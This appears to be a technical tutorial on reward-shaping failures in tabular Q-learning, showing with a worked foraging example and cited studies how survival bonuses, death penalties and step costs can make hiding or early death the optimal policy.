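# Reward-shaping failures in tabular Q-learning: why an agent can learn to survive by never collecting the reward

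## Q-learning, rewards and the agent that stays in its shelter

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The reward is a number that the designer's code returns after every action. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, is one of the simplest reinforcement learning methods. In its tabular form, the agent keeps a table with one entry for each action in each situation, and adjusts an entry whenever it tries that action there. Designers often add extra rewards to the reward for the task itself, to guide the agent or help it learn faster. This is called reward shaping, and the course notes *Reward shaping* describe the additions as small "fake" rewards that help a learner converge more quickly. One example is a bonus for every step the agent stays alive.

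Suppose an agent's task is to leave a shelter and gather food, with some risk of dying outside. During training, the agent learns to stay indoors, and the amount of food it eats falls to zero. In periodic tests, however, it lives longer and earns more reward per episode (one run, from the start until the agent dies or the program stops it). These are the two curves a designer is most likely to plot, so training appears to be going well.

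### The foraging problem

A very small version of this task shows most of what can go wrong. The agent's state describes its current situation, and at each step the agent picks an action. In this version, the shelter is the only state where it has a choice, and it can either stay or forage.

| Action and outcome | Probability | Reward | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 1 | b | The agent is in the shelter |
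| Forage and survive | 1 − p | b + F | The agent is back in the shelter |
| Forage and die | p | −D | The episode ends |

The agent receives a survival bonus b for each step it stays alive and a food reward F, which represents the task. A death penalty D is subtracted when it dies. The defaults are b = 1, D = 100 and p = 0.1, where p is the probability that a trip is fatal. F has no default because how large it needs to be is much of what a designer wants to know. These numbers are invented, and the results below are calculated from them, not measured in an experiment.

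The problem leaves out a lot. The agent never gets hungry, so food matters only through F. Food is also a single action away, whereas in many tasks the reward is sparse, meaning that it is zero on almost every step and comes only after a long sequence of correct actions. An agent that stays in its shelter never dies, so the training program has to cap the length of each episode, for example at 500 steps.

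With F = 10, an untrained agent that picks between its two actions at random forages on half its steps and dies on one step in twenty. It therefore lives for 20 steps on average, made up of ten stays, nine successful foraging trips and one fatal trip, and its total reward is 10 × 1 + 9 × 11 − 100 = 9. An agent that always stays lives for all 500 steps and collects a reward of 500, but it never eats.

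### What the agent maximises

A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, such as "always stay" or "always forage". Q-learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the discounted sum of all rewards from now on. Each reward is multiplied by the discount factor γ, a number below 1, once for every step it lies in the future. The foraging problem uses γ = 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of its face value, and a reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

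That sum is finite only because of the discount. With γ = 1, an agent that stayed in its shelter forever would have an infinite return, which couldn't be meaningfully compared with the return from foraging.

Death leads to a terminal state, which ends the episode. The agent receives no reward after that, so the terminal state has a value of zero. Whether this is bad depends on the reward the agent would have collected if it had survived. An agent that receives a survival bonus at each step loses all its future bonuses when it dies.

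### The update, term by term

The entries in the table are Q-values. Q(s,a) is the learner's estimate of the discounted reward that follows from taking action a in state s and acting greedily afterwards, which means always taking the action with the highest Q-value. For the foraging problem the whole table has two entries, one for staying and one for foraging. After each step the agent applies one rule:

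Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,·) − Q(s,a)]

Here r is the reward just received and s′ is the agent's new state. The term max Q(s′,·) is the highest Q-value in s′, the agent's current best estimate of the value of continuing from there, and γ discounts it by one step. The sum r + γ max Q(s′,·) is the target, a new estimate of the same quantity as Q(s,a) that includes one step of actual experience. The bracket is the gap between the target and the old estimate, and the step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that gap the update closes. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, write the same update as a weighted average, with weight 1 − α on the old value and α on the target.

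The update rule includes neither a map of the world nor the probability of dying, so the agent learns about both indirectly, from what happens to it. Because of the max, the target uses the value of the best known next action, even if the agent then takes a different one.

With F = 30 and α = 0.1, an agent partway through training might have a Q-value of 20 for staying and 5 for foraging. If it forages and survives, the reward is 1 + 30 = 31. The best Q-value in the shelter is 20, so the target is 31 + 0.99 × 20 = 50.8. The target is 45.8 above the current Q-value for foraging, which rises by a tenth of that difference, from 5 to 9.58.

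If the agent had died on that trip, the target would have been just −100, because no reward follows a terminal state. The gap would have been −105 and the new Q-value −5.5.

Programmers have to write the terminal case separately, and it is easy to get wrong. If the code treats the dead agent as though it were back in the shelter, where the next episode begins, it adds future reward that the agent can no longer collect. Once the Q-value for staying has reached its full 100, the target after a death becomes −100 + 99 = −1, so dying carries almost no penalty. The opposite error is to leave out the future term on ordinary steps as well. Dancy's course walk-through of a Q-learning agent that crosses a Minecraft maze with lava in it gives the terminal case its own branch, which uses only the reward. But in the code as printed, the call on ordinary steps also sets the terminal flag, so no update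 includes the future term and the table can hold only immediate rewards. In the foraging problem, both errors remove the advantage in future reward that surviving should have over dying. This makes the agent take more risks than its rewards justify, so neither error is likely to explain an agent that stays in its shelter.

Unlike dying, reaching the 500-step limit ends the episode only for the convenience of the training program, so the update on the last step should still include the discounted value of the next state.

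### Trying the other action

The update rule specifies how estimates change, but not which action the agent should try. An agent that always took the action with the highest Q-value could miss a better action forever because its first few attempts at that action went badly. The usual remedy is ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the one with the highest Q-value. Dancy's agent breaks ties at random, which matters at the start, when every Q-value is zero.

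With ε = 0.1 and two actions, half of the random picks are the action the agent would have taken anyway. An agent that has settled on staying therefore forages on one step in twenty and dies on one step in two hundred.

Food per training episode hardly changes when an agent learns to hide. However rarely it goes out, it survives nine trips on average before the fatal one, provided the episode runs long enough. With a limit of 500 steps, an agent whose table favours hiding still eats about eight meals per training episode, all on random excursions, compared with nine for the untrained agent. The collapse in foraging shows up in food per step, or in test episodes with ε set to zero. The figures in the opening example assume tests with ε set to zero.

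### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Under certain conditions, Q-learning converges with probability 1 to the optimal Q-values, each of which is the expected return from taking an action in a given state and following an optimal policy afterwards. Watkins outlined the proof in 1989, and Watkins and Dayan gave it in detail in 1992. The proof assumes a world with finitely many states and actions, where the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action. It also assumes that rewards are bounded, and that the agent stores its Q-values in a look-up table and tries every action in every state infinitely often. The step sizes for each state-action pair must shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite, but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite, as with a step size of 1/(k + 1) on the k-th try.

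The step sizes must have an infinite sum so that the estimates can move as far as they need to from a bad starting point, and a finite sum of squares so that the noise dies down. Dancy's code, like a lot of practical code, uses a fixed step size, here α = 0.1, which fails the second requirement. In the foraging problem, a Q-value under a fixed step size never quite settles and jumps after every lucky or fatal trip.

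Watkins and Dayan prove the convergence theorem with an imaginary card game. Each card records the state, action, reward, next state and step size α from one step of experience. The cards are stacked in order, with the newest on top and the starting Q-values on the bottom card. To take an action, the player searches down from the top for a card that matches the state and action, then tosses a coin that lands heads with probability α. On heads, the player collects the card's reward and moves to its next state, using only the cards below from then on. On tails, the player throws the card away and keeps searching. A player who reaches the bottom card receives the starting value and stops. The learner's Q-values at any moment, even before convergence, are exactly the optimal values of this game. Under the theorem's conditions, the game comes to resemble the real environment as the deck grows.

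A Q-learner's values are therefore always correct for its deck of recorded experiences, but that deck may be a poor sample of the world. Suppose all values start at zero and the agent has foraged once and died. With α = 0.1, foraging in the card game yields −100 one time in ten and the starting value of zero otherwise, for an average of −10. The update rule gives the same number. Nine in ten real foraging trips are safe, but no card records a safe trip yet, and this is one way learning can stall.

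Watkins and Dayan acknowledge that trying every state-action pair infinitely often may seem a strong condition, but argue that under the theorem's stochastic conditions no method could be sure of finding an optimal policy with less. No finite training run meets this condition, and the theorem gives no rate at which the estimates approach their limits. They also sketch an extension to γ = 1 for environments where the agent always ends up in a terminal state whatever it does, which excludes environments where it can stay in a shelter forever.

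The Q-table converges to values that are optimal for the reward as the designer wrote it. If that reward makes hiding the best policy, a Q-learner that meets every condition of the convergence guarantee will learn to hide, and more training will only make it hide more reliably.

### The reward and the task metric

A designer therefore needs a task metric, separate from the reward, that measures what the designer actually wants. Here it is the food eaten per episode in tests without random actions. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues explain that any performance measure ranks the possible policies, that different measures usually rank them differently, and that even a good learning algorithm can only optimize for the ranking it is given. They advise that the true reward, before any shaping, should if possible be equivalent to the main metric for judging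 the trained agent. In the foraging problem, that would mean rewarding only food. A survival bonus and a death penalty reflect a designer's ideas about how to get food, but they are added to the same total as the reward for food itself.

Reward curves normally show the undiscounted total per episode, but Q-learning maximises the discounted return, and the two can disagree about which policy is better. With F = 30, an agent that forages on every step collects 9 × 31 − 100 = 179 per episode on average, and an agent that hides collects 500. The hider's total equals the step limit, so a limit of 5,000 would have made it 5,000. With γ = 0.99, however, the bonus on the 500th step is discounted to less than one per cent of its face value, and foraging has the higher discounted return at F = 30 (the threshold, which the next section derives, is about 22). Knox and colleagues leave out discounting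 when they compare outcomes, which they think is generally correct for tasks with episodes, but they note that nearly all the driving papers they reviewed used discounting.

The task metric alone is not enough either. Knox and colleagues examined ten of those papers closely and judged that eight had shaped rewards. Most of the eight compared their trained policies by measures other than return, and only three reported return at all. Without the return, a reader who learns that a car collides often can't tell how much of the fault lies with the learning algorithm and how much with the reward. Similarly, a food count of zero shows that the agent failed at the task but not why.

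Two agents trained with different food rewards, F = 10 and F = 30, might both stay in the shelter for all 500 steps of a test, eat nothing and score 500. The agent with F = 10 has found the best policy for its reward, and further exploration should not change what it does. The agent with F = 30 has not learned the better policy, perhaps because it died on its first few trips and has seldom gone out since. Knox and colleagues mention a similar worry about cars, that a heavy collision penalty could leave a learner stuck in a "conservative local optimum of not moving". Raising the food reward is the natural fix for the agent with F = 10, while the agent with F = 30 needs a change in how it learns. So before changing anything, the designer has to find out whether the reward favours hiding or the agent has failed to discover that foraging is better.

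## How to work out whether hiding is the best policy under a given reward

A short calculation shows whether the reward favours hiding in the foraging problem, without a training run. It compares staying in the shelter forever with making one trip for food and hiding afterwards.

### The foraging threshold

An agent that hides collects the survival bonus b on every step. The discounted sum of these bonuses is H = b/(1−γ), which is 100 with the default numbers. One more step in the shelter gives the agent b now and leaves it with H from the next step on, so the total is b + γH, which equals H.

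A trip has two possible outcomes. With probability 1 − p the agent survives, collects b + F and goes back to hiding, for a total of b + F + γH, or F + H. With probability p it dies and gets −D. The trip beats staying if

(1−p)(F + H) − pD > H

which rearranges to

(1−p)F > pK, where K = D + b/(1−γ).

K is the total reward the agent loses by dying, which is the death penalty plus all the future survival bonus it forfeits. The left side is the average food reward from a trip, and the right side is the average loss from dying on one. Dividing both sides by 1 − p gives the foraging threshold, pK/(1 − p), which the food reward must exceed.

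With D = 100 and b = 1, K is 200 and the threshold is 0.1 × 200/0.9, or about 22.2. At F = 10, a trip has an expected food reward of 9 and an expected loss of 20, so it leaves the agent 11 worse off than staying. At F = 30, the expected food reward is 27 and the expected loss is still 20, so the trip leaves the agent 7 better off.

Comparing a single trip with hiding is enough, because an agent that comes home safely faces the same choice again. If one trip is worse than hiding on average, so is every later trip, and a series of them can't add up to a gain. If one trip is better, the agent should forage on every step. Foraging on every step has an expected return of about 164 at F = 30 and about −1 at F = 10, compared with 100 for hiding.

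### A survival bonus is a death penalty in another form

The threshold depends on b and D only through K, so a designer can see at once what each of them contributes.

| Survival bonus b | Death penalty D | γ | K | Food must be worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.99 | 200 | 22.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 100 | 11.1 |
| 0 | 100 | 0.99 | 100 | 11.1 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.9 | 110 | 12.2 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.999 | 1,100 | 122.2 |

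The second and third rows match because, at γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 per step acts exactly like a death penalty of 100. Under the bonus alone, an agent that dies loses a stream of future bonuses worth 100 at the moment of death. Under the penalty alone, it pays 100 at that same moment. Whatever the agent does and whenever it dies, its return is exactly 100 higher under the bonus than under the penalty, so the two rewards rank all policies identically. (In the language of potential-based shaping, they differ by a constant potential.)

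A designer who adds +1 per step as mild encouragement has therefore set a large death penalty, perhaps without noticing, and adding the explicit penalty as well doubles it. The size of the hidden penalty also depends on γ, which people usually choose for other reasons. At γ = 0.999, the same bonus is equivalent to a penalty of 1,000. As γ approaches 1, the threshold grows without limit, so any fixed food reward eventually falls below it.

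Lowering γ to 0.9 brings the threshold down to 12.2, nearly all of which comes from D. This is an easy fix here because food is a single action away. If food were 50 steps away, a discount factor of 0.9 would shrink its reward to about 0.5% of its undiscounted value.

### When the reward leaves out food

F may be zero because the designer assumed that an agent trained to survive would eat, or because the line of code that rewards eating never runs. The left side of the inequality is then zero, so hiding is optimal for any positive K and any nonzero risk, no matter how long the agent trains or how well it explores.

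Putting the rewards in a sensible order is not enough either. With F = 10, the foraging problem ranks eating above staying and staying above death, yet hiding is still the best policy. In *Tiered Reward*, Zhou, Raman and colleagues (2022) tested the equivalent order on a small grid world with a goal and a lava square. They drew 1,000 random rewards in which lava paid less than an ordinary square and an ordinary square less than the goal. In 90.5 per cent of cases the resulting policy was "dominated", meaning that some other policy did at least as well at every point in time, both at having reached the goal and at having stayed out of the lava, and did better on at least one of these at some point. The percentage comes from one grid and one way of drawing rewards, so it does not estimate how often designers go wrong. To repair such rewards, Zhou and colleagues use the quantity derived above,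 the reward of an ordinary square divided by 1 − γ, which is the value of staying on ordinary squares forever.

### Adding starvation

If hiding eventually kills the agent, survival alone can give it a reason to eat. Suppose a fed agent can stay in the shelter for 19 steps, and a twentieth consecutive step there without food kills it, at the usual penalty of 100. Food itself still pays nothing. The expected returns for an agent that has just eaten are:

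| Policy | Expected discounted return |
|---|---|
| Forage on every step | −83.5 |
| Forage on every tenth step | 1.8 |
| Forage on every twentieth step, the last safe moment | 37.4 |
| Never forage | −65.2 |

The best policy is to wait until the last safe moment before each trip. Every trip carries the same one-in-ten risk of death and gains the agent only another 19 safe steps, so it should make as few trips as possible. Going out on every step is even worse than starving, because it kills the agent after ten steps on average.

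Starvation doesn't change the foraging threshold, because a trip still gains or loses (1−p)F − pK compared with staying safe. If that value is positive, the agent should forage on every step to collect the gain as early and as often as possible. If it is negative, the agent should delay the loss as long as it can. Starvation therefore changes the best policy only when food is worth less than 22.2, from never eating to eating at the last moment.

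Whether last-moment eating counts as a failure depends on the task metric. In a 500-step test, the last-moment agent eats about 8.4 meals on average, only slightly fewer than the 9 eaten by an agent that forages on every step and soon dies. But the last-moment agent eats far less food per step.

Rewarding the agent for being fed gives it a different incentive from rewarding it for being alive. In the student project *Applying Reward Shaping and Optimal Reward Search to a Novel Grid-World Setting*, Juneja, Chanduka and colleagues trained a tabular Q-learner on a 6 × 6 grid with a source of fat in one corner and a source of protein in the opposite one. The baseline reward was 1 for each step on which the agent was satiated in both foods, 0.01 for one food and 0 for neither. Satiation in each food wore off with probability 0.1 per step. The agent couldn't die, so it had no risk to postpone,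 and it received less reward whenever it was hungry. The best policy was to go back and forth between the two sources.

### Hunger that the agent cannot see

The last-moment policy works only if the agent can tell how long ago it ate. In a Q-table, that means a pair of entries for each of the 20 hunger levels, 40 in all. Juneja and colleagues did the same on a smaller scale by including in the state which foods the agent was satiated in.

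If the designer leaves hunger out of the state, the table goes back to two entries and the agent has to treat every moment in the shelter alike. Its greedy policy must be either "always stay", worth −65.2, or "always forage", worth −83.5. Staying is better, so the agent stays in the shelter and starves. Going out at random on one step in ten would be better than either, at about −39, but a greedy policy doesn't randomise.

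*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) describes an even simpler case, the Last Moment problem. An agent can stay where it is for no reward, or jump for a reward of 1 into a trap that gives a reward of −1 on every step afterwards. The episode ends after a fixed number of steps, so the right policy is to stay until the final step and then jump. An agent that knows the remaining time can learn this. Without that information, and if the episode lasts more than one step, the best it can do is never jump.

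This problem is generally called state aliasing, which means that two situations that need different actions look the same to the agent. It arises when a resource is limited and the agent can't observe how much remains. *Racing the Clock* (2026), which studies agents that search rooms for objects with a limited number of actions, describes the same problem when the policy's input omits the remaining budget. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) addresses it by writing the remaining budget into the text that the agent reads at each turn.

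Aliasing also distorts the risks that the agent learns from. Pardo and colleagues point out that when a cause of termination is missing from the state, termination looks random, with a probability that depends on the agent's own behaviour. In the foraging problem, an agent that always hides dies on one stay in twenty. Foraging kills it on one trip in ten, so staying looks safer and it keeps hiding. If starvation came after five steps, staying would look more dangerous than foraging, and the agent would start to go out. But an agent that eats all the time almost never starves, so staying would soon look harmless. The agent could then drift back to hiding, and its Q-values might never settle.

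### Episodes that end too early

An agent that can see its hunger may still never learn that hunger can kill it. Suppose starvation takes 600 steps, every episode starts with a fed agent, and the training program stops each episode at step 500. The agent never starves in training, so it learns to hide just as if the designer had never programmed starvation.

The usual correction for a training time limit is to include the next state's value in the last update. That doesn't fix the problem here, although Pardo and colleagues show how much it can matter. They trained tabular Q-learners on a grid with one goal worth 50, another worth 20, and a penalty of 1 per move, in episodes of three steps. A learner that treated the time limit as a real ending went for the nearest goal, even when it was too far away to reach in time. A learner that used the correction went for the more valuable goal from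 anywhere on the grid, which is right if the task has no time limit.

But that correction is only as accurate as the estimate it uses. In the starvation example, the agent never acts at hunger levels of 500 and above, so the table still holds its starting values there. Pardo and colleagues note that the method needs reliable predictions, and recommend randomising the initial states when episodes are too short to explore from a fixed start. Here, some episodes would have to start with the agent already close to starving. Making episodes longer would help less than one might expect, because with ε = 0.1 a hiding agent makes random trips so often that it has only about a 0.6% chance of getting through 100 steps without one.

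If the time limit is a real part of the task, the state should include the remaining time, and the agent may then learn to exploit it. In one test by Pardo and colleagues, a simulated one-legged robot earned reward for moving forward. When its input included the remaining time, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end, when falling would no longer lose it any reward. Without the remaining time as input, and with γ = 1, a robot learned to stay in place and collect the bonus for staying alive. These robots used a neural-network method, so hiding for the bonus is not limited to Q-tables.

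### When scarcity makes an agent cautious or reckless

So far the agent has either been safe or been one known step from starving. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) analyses a more general case in which the reward is itself the resource that keeps the agent going. The agent starts with a budget, each reward or loss changes it, and the process stops if it reaches zero. The objective is to maximise the expected undiscounted total over a fixed number of steps, with no built-in preference for or against risk. Earlier work on such problems, such as *Survival Multiarmed Bandits with Bootstrapping Methods* (2024), added an explicit term for aversion to ruin, whereas here any caution has to come from the set-up.

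Two effects pull in opposite directions. An agent that runs out of budget loses all its future rewards, which makes it cautious, as K does in the foraging problem. But it also can't lose more than it has. With a budget of 10, a loss of 100 costs it only 10, and this limited liability makes it reckless. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that which effect wins depends on the budget and on the number of steps left:

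| Budget | Steps left | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Many | Cautious: takes the action most likely to keep it going |
| Low | Few | Reckless: ignores how bad the bad outcomes are |
| Large enough | Any | Risk-neutral: takes the action with the highest expected reward |

"Large enough" depends on the horizon. A budget that could absorb the worst possible loss on every remaining step is always sufficient.

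The main example is an assistant whose budget is the user's satisfaction. It can ask for more detail, which always earns 1. It can give a moderate answer, which earns 10 with probability 0.9 and loses 20 otherwise, for an average of 7. Or it can give an extremely detailed answer, which earns 10 with probability 0.95 and loses 100 otherwise, for an average of 4.5. The moderate answer has the highest average. But with one round left and a budget of 10, neither loss can exceed 10, so the averages become 1, 8 and 9, and the assistant picks the extremely detailed answer. With a low budget and many rounds ahead, it keeps asking for more detail and builds up satisfaction slowly. Above a budget of about 20, it eventually goes back to the moderate answer.

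The recklessness is easier to check in a second example. A player with a budget of 1 chooses between a silver coin that always pays 1 and a gold coin that wins or loses 10 with equal probability. The gold coin pays 0 on average, but a player with 1 can only lose 1. Over three rounds, starting with gold therefore gives an expected final budget of about 6.9, against 6.5 for starting with silver. Over ten rounds, silver is the better start. Jarne Ornia and colleagues gave this choice to five language models. The three reasoning models took the gold coin in the short game when allowed to reason at length, and all five models took silver in the long one. The researchers present this as an illustration and don't claim statistical significance.

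For someone setting a death penalty, the most useful result is that a larger penalty may not change the agent's behavior. In the assistant example, increasing the loss of 100 has no effect at low budgets, because the agent already ignores any loss beyond its last few points. Raising the reward for an alternative whose outcomes don't overlap with the bad one does work. In this example, that means raising the reward for the neutral outcome of asking for more detail. The foraging problem doesn't have ignored losses, since the agent receives the full penalty D when it dies, but replacing D with an energy budget that stops at zero would introduce them.

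The model assumes a single resource and an agent that knows all the probabilities. Jarne Ornia and colleagues solved their examples by working backwards from the last step, so the results describe the best policy for the reward. They leave open whether a Q-learner would find that policy.

### Value iteration as a general test

The one-line inequality works because every safe trip leads back to the same shelter. With hunger levels, several rooms or food that moves about, the designer needs a method that handles many states. Value iteration is the standard one. It requires the ingredients that the tutorial *MDP* lists: the probability of each next state for each action, the rewards and the discount factor. It starts with a value of zero for every state and then sweeps through them again and again, applying

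V(s) ← max over a of Σ P(s′|s,a) [r + γV(s′)]

For each action, the sum averages the reward plus the discounted value of the next state over all possible outcomes, and the state's value is that of its best action. The Q-learning update is similar but uses only the outcome that occurred. Value iteration weights every outcome by its true probability, so its result doesn't depend on luck or exploration. The values converge to those of the best policy, which can be far from what an untrained agent would get. In the worked example *Gridworld*, the best values are much larger than those under random moves because a random agent keeps bumping into the edge of the grid.

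The foraging problem has one live state, so each sweep compares two values. Staying gives 1 + 0.99V. With F = 20, foraging gives 0.9 × (21 + 0.99V) − 10, or 8.9 + 0.891V. V starts at zero, so in the first sweep foraging gives 8.9 and staying gives 1. Foraging gives more for the first 33 sweeps, while V rises towards 80. From the 34th sweep on, staying gives more, and V rises slowly to 100. Hiding is the best policy because 20 is below the threshold of 22.2, but a designer who stopped after 20 sweeps would have concluded the opposite. The sweeps should continue until the values have practically stopped changing. At γ = 0.99 this can take several hundred sweeps, which a computer can run in a fraction of a second for a table of this size.

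The early sweeps are correct for an agent whose task is about to end. The k-th sweep gives the best action with k steps left before the task really ends. With F = 20, an agent should hide until 33 steps remain and then forage on every one of them, because by then it would lose little future bonus by dying. Jarne Ornia and colleagues found the same shift from caution to boldness at short horizons, and here it appears without any limit on the agent's losses.

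Value iteration is most useful when the best policy is hard to guess. In the earlier example, the agent starves on the twentieth step without food, and eating earns no reward. Suppose that half of the safe trips now find no food. If the agent waits until the last safe moment, it gets only one attempt, which fails more than half the time. Value iteration over the 20 hunger levels shows that the agent should start going out after 15 steps without food, which allows five attempts. That policy has an expected return of about −4, compared with −44 for waiting until the end.

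A designer can run the same calculation on the reward exactly as the training code computes it and check whether the best policy eats. If it never eats, the reward is at fault. If it eats but the trained agent doesn't, the fault is in the learning or in a state that leaves out something the calculation included.

In practice the transition probabilities are often unknown, but a rough estimate may be enough. Solving the inequality for p shows that foraging is better than hiding when p is below F/(F + K). At F = 30 and K = 200, that limit is about 0.13. If the true risk is 0.1, a designer would need to log roughly 400 trips for the estimate to be two standard errors below the limit. At F = 100 and the same K, the limit is 1/3, and a few dozen trips would be enough.

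## How to set the survival bonus, step cost and death penalty

The foraging threshold of 22.2 applies when a successful agent returns to the shelter and keeps collecting its bonus. Many tasks end when the agent succeeds, for example by reaching the exit of a maze. In these tasks, the agent loses its future bonuses whether it succeeds or dies, so a survival bonus does much more damage.

### Food that ends the episode

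Suppose that eating ends the episode and that the last step pays only F. Hiding is still worth H = b/(1−γ) = 100, while a trip is now worth (1−p)F − pD. The trip beats hiding if

F > (H + pD)/(1−p)

which is 110/0.9, or about 122.2. That is exactly 100 more than before, because the food now has to make up for the bonuses that a surviving forager used to keep. At F = 30, which was enough when the agent could eat repeatedly, a trip is worth 17 and hiding is worth 100.

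A bonus that is too large also rewards delay, even when there is no danger. An agent that collects the bonus for t steps and then eats has a return of H + γᵗ(F − H). With F = 10, the return is 10 if the agent eats at once and about 67 if it first waits 100 steps. Whenever F is less than H, the return grows with t, so the agent does best by never eating.

The simplest fix is to remove the survival bonus. With b = 0, the threshold falls to 11.1, the same as for food that the agent can eat repeatedly, and the death penalty still discourages moves that risk death.

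### Replacing the bonus with a step cost

Designers who want the agent to hurry often also subtract a step cost c from the reward on every step. The effective cost of death from the previous section then becomes K = D − c/(1−γ), because death ends the step costs. The table covers the earlier case of food that the agent can eat repeatedly, with D = 100 and γ = 0.99.

| Reward per step | Value of hiding forever | K | Food must be worth more than |
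|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 100 | 200 | 22.2 |
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 11.1 |
| −0.5 | −50 | 50 | 5.6 |
| −1 | −100 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | −200 | −100 | −11.1 |

At c = 1, dying and staying in the shelter forever give the agent the same return. When c is higher, K is negative and the agent gets a higher return by dying quickly than by hiding. In the last row, it would go outside even if there were no food there, because dying ends the step cost. Hiding and early exit therefore come from opposite errors in the same number, so a designer who fixes one by changing the reward per step can easily cause the other.

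Whether early exit is the best policy overall depends on how far away the food is. Suppose the shelter stands next to a cliff, and jumping off it ends the episode at the usual penalty of 100. If the agent can eat repeatedly, one step from home, at F = 10, foraging remains better than jumping until c reaches 11. Now suppose instead that the food is worth 30, ends the episode and lies at the end of a long but safe walk. The agent should make the walk only if the reward per step lies between two limits:

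| Length of the walk | Below this reward per step, jumping is best | Above this reward per step, hiding is best |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | −13.3 | 0.3 |
| 100 steps | −1.75 | 0.3 |
| 500 steps | −1.01 | 0.3 |

The upper limit is (1−γ)F however far away the food is, but the lower limit approaches −(1−γ)D, which is −1, as the walk to the food gets longer. A step cost of 2 is harmless when the food is 10 steps away, but at 100 steps it makes jumping off the cliff better than walking to the food. An agent that hasn't found the food yet can only compare the cliff with the shelter, so early in training it may jump whenever the step cost is above 1.

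Penalizing actions can also teach an agent to hide if waiting carries no penalty. In *Simulating, Fast and Slow* (2024), a policy decides at each step whether to call a simulator, and each call reduces the return by 1. With that reward alone, a policy that never called the simulator would get the highest possible return, zero, without reaching its target. To prevent this, the paper penalizes every unsuccessful ending so that the total return is −L − 1, where L is the maximum number of calls. A success returns at least −L, so every success beats every failure. The equivalent mistake in the foraging problem would be to penalize trips but not time in the shelter.

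### The Tiered Reward rule

Zhou and colleagues, whose random rewards for a small grid world mostly failed, propose a rule that rules out both errors without any knowledge of the map. Their Tiered Reward sorts states into obstacles, background and goals, where reaching an obstacle or a goal ends the episode. As Zhou and colleagues state it, the rewards must satisfy

obstacle reward < background reward/(1−γ) < goal reward

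In the foraging problem, the middle term is H, so the left half of the rule means that K must be positive, and the right half means that F must be greater than H. When the food is worth 30, the rule allows any reward per step between −1 and 0.3, the range that works at every distance in the table above.

The rule guarantees a Pareto-optimal policy, meaning one that no other policy dominates. An agent that reaches the goal after t steps gets a return of H + γᵗ(F − H), which falls as t grows if F is greater than H. An agent that hits an obstacle after t steps gets H − γᵗK, which rises with t if K is positive. Reaching goals earlier or hitting obstacles later therefore always increases the return. If some policy dominated the one with the highest return, it would reach goals earlier or hit obstacles later without giving up anything in exchange, so its return would be even higher, which is a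 contradiction.

Zhou and colleagues compare three rewards on the grid world, with γ = 0.9:

| Lava | Background | Goal | Background/(1−γ) | Resulting policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.1 | 1 | −1 | Pareto-optimal |
| −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | Pareto-optimal |
| −1 | −0.9 | 0 | −9 | Dominated |

All three have the intuitive order, with lava lowest, background next and the goal highest. But in the third, the total penalty for wandering forever is 9, while the penalty for lava is only 1. Falling into lava is then better than reaching the goal whenever the lava is at least two steps nearer. The resulting policy is bad at both reaching the goal and avoiding the lava.

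The first reward in the table is exactly on the boundary, so it fails the strict inequality, but it still gives a Pareto-optimal policy. The rule is sufficient but not necessary. It has to work on maps where the goal is hundreds of steps away, so it excludes many harmless rewards on a small map.

For tasks with subgoals, Zhou and colleagues extend the rule to any number of tiers. All rewards are zero or negative, and each tier's reward must be lower than the next tier's reward divided by 1 − γ. The best policy moves up through the tiers as fast as it can while avoiding falling to a lower one. In a grid where the agent had to collect four flags in order before reaching the goal, a Q-learner learned faster with these rewards than with −1 per step and +1 at the goal. Part of the benefit may come from exploration, which negative rewards encourage when the Q-values start at zero.

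The rewards grow quickly in size, though. With γ = 0.99 and five tiers, one version runs from 0 at the top through −5 and −505 to −5,050,505 at the bottom. When Zhou and colleagues compressed such rewards to between −1 and 0 for a neural network, the upper tiers became almost impossible to tell apart. They lowered γ to 0.5 to reduce the problem, but using more than five tiers still slowed learning in one of their three test environments.

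### How much risk the agent should accept

Tiered Reward does not determine whether the agent should take a dangerous trip. Suppose food ends the episode and F = 110, with the default bonus and death penalty. These values satisfy the rule because −100 < 100 < 110. But a trip is worth 0.9 × 110 − 10 = 89 and hiding is worth 100, so the best policy still never eats. Hiding is Pareto-optimal because no policy that goes outside avoids death as reliably.

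Zhou and colleagues ask whether a 5 per cent better chance of reaching the goal would justify an 8 per cent higher chance of hitting an obstacle, and they find no general answer. They propose being indifferent between two policies when neither dominates the other. On their grid, always moving right is slightly more likely to reach the goal than always moving left, but it is also more likely to end in the lava, so neither policy dominates.

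In the foraging problem, the designer can choose the acceptable risk directly. For food that ends the episode, rearranging the inequality gives the highest risk of death at which a trip is still worth taking:

p < (F − H)/(F + D)

With no bonus or step cost, H is zero and the limit is F/(F + D). A designer who is willing to lose one agent in five can keep D = 100 and set F = 25. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the best policy, so only the ratio between F and D matters. Any reward per step then moves the limit:

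| Reward per step, with F = 25 and D = 100 | Highest acceptable risk of death |
|---|---|
| +0.25 | 0% |
| +0.1 | 12% |
| 0 | 20% |
| −0.1 | 28% |
| −0.5 | 60% |
| −1 | 100% |

A step cost of 0.1 raises the acceptable risk from 20 to 28 per cent, even though it is only a thousandth of the death penalty of 100. It makes sense to decide on the acceptable risk first, with the reward per step at zero, and to recalculate it after adding a step cost to encourage speed.

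### One grid world, from painful to pleasant

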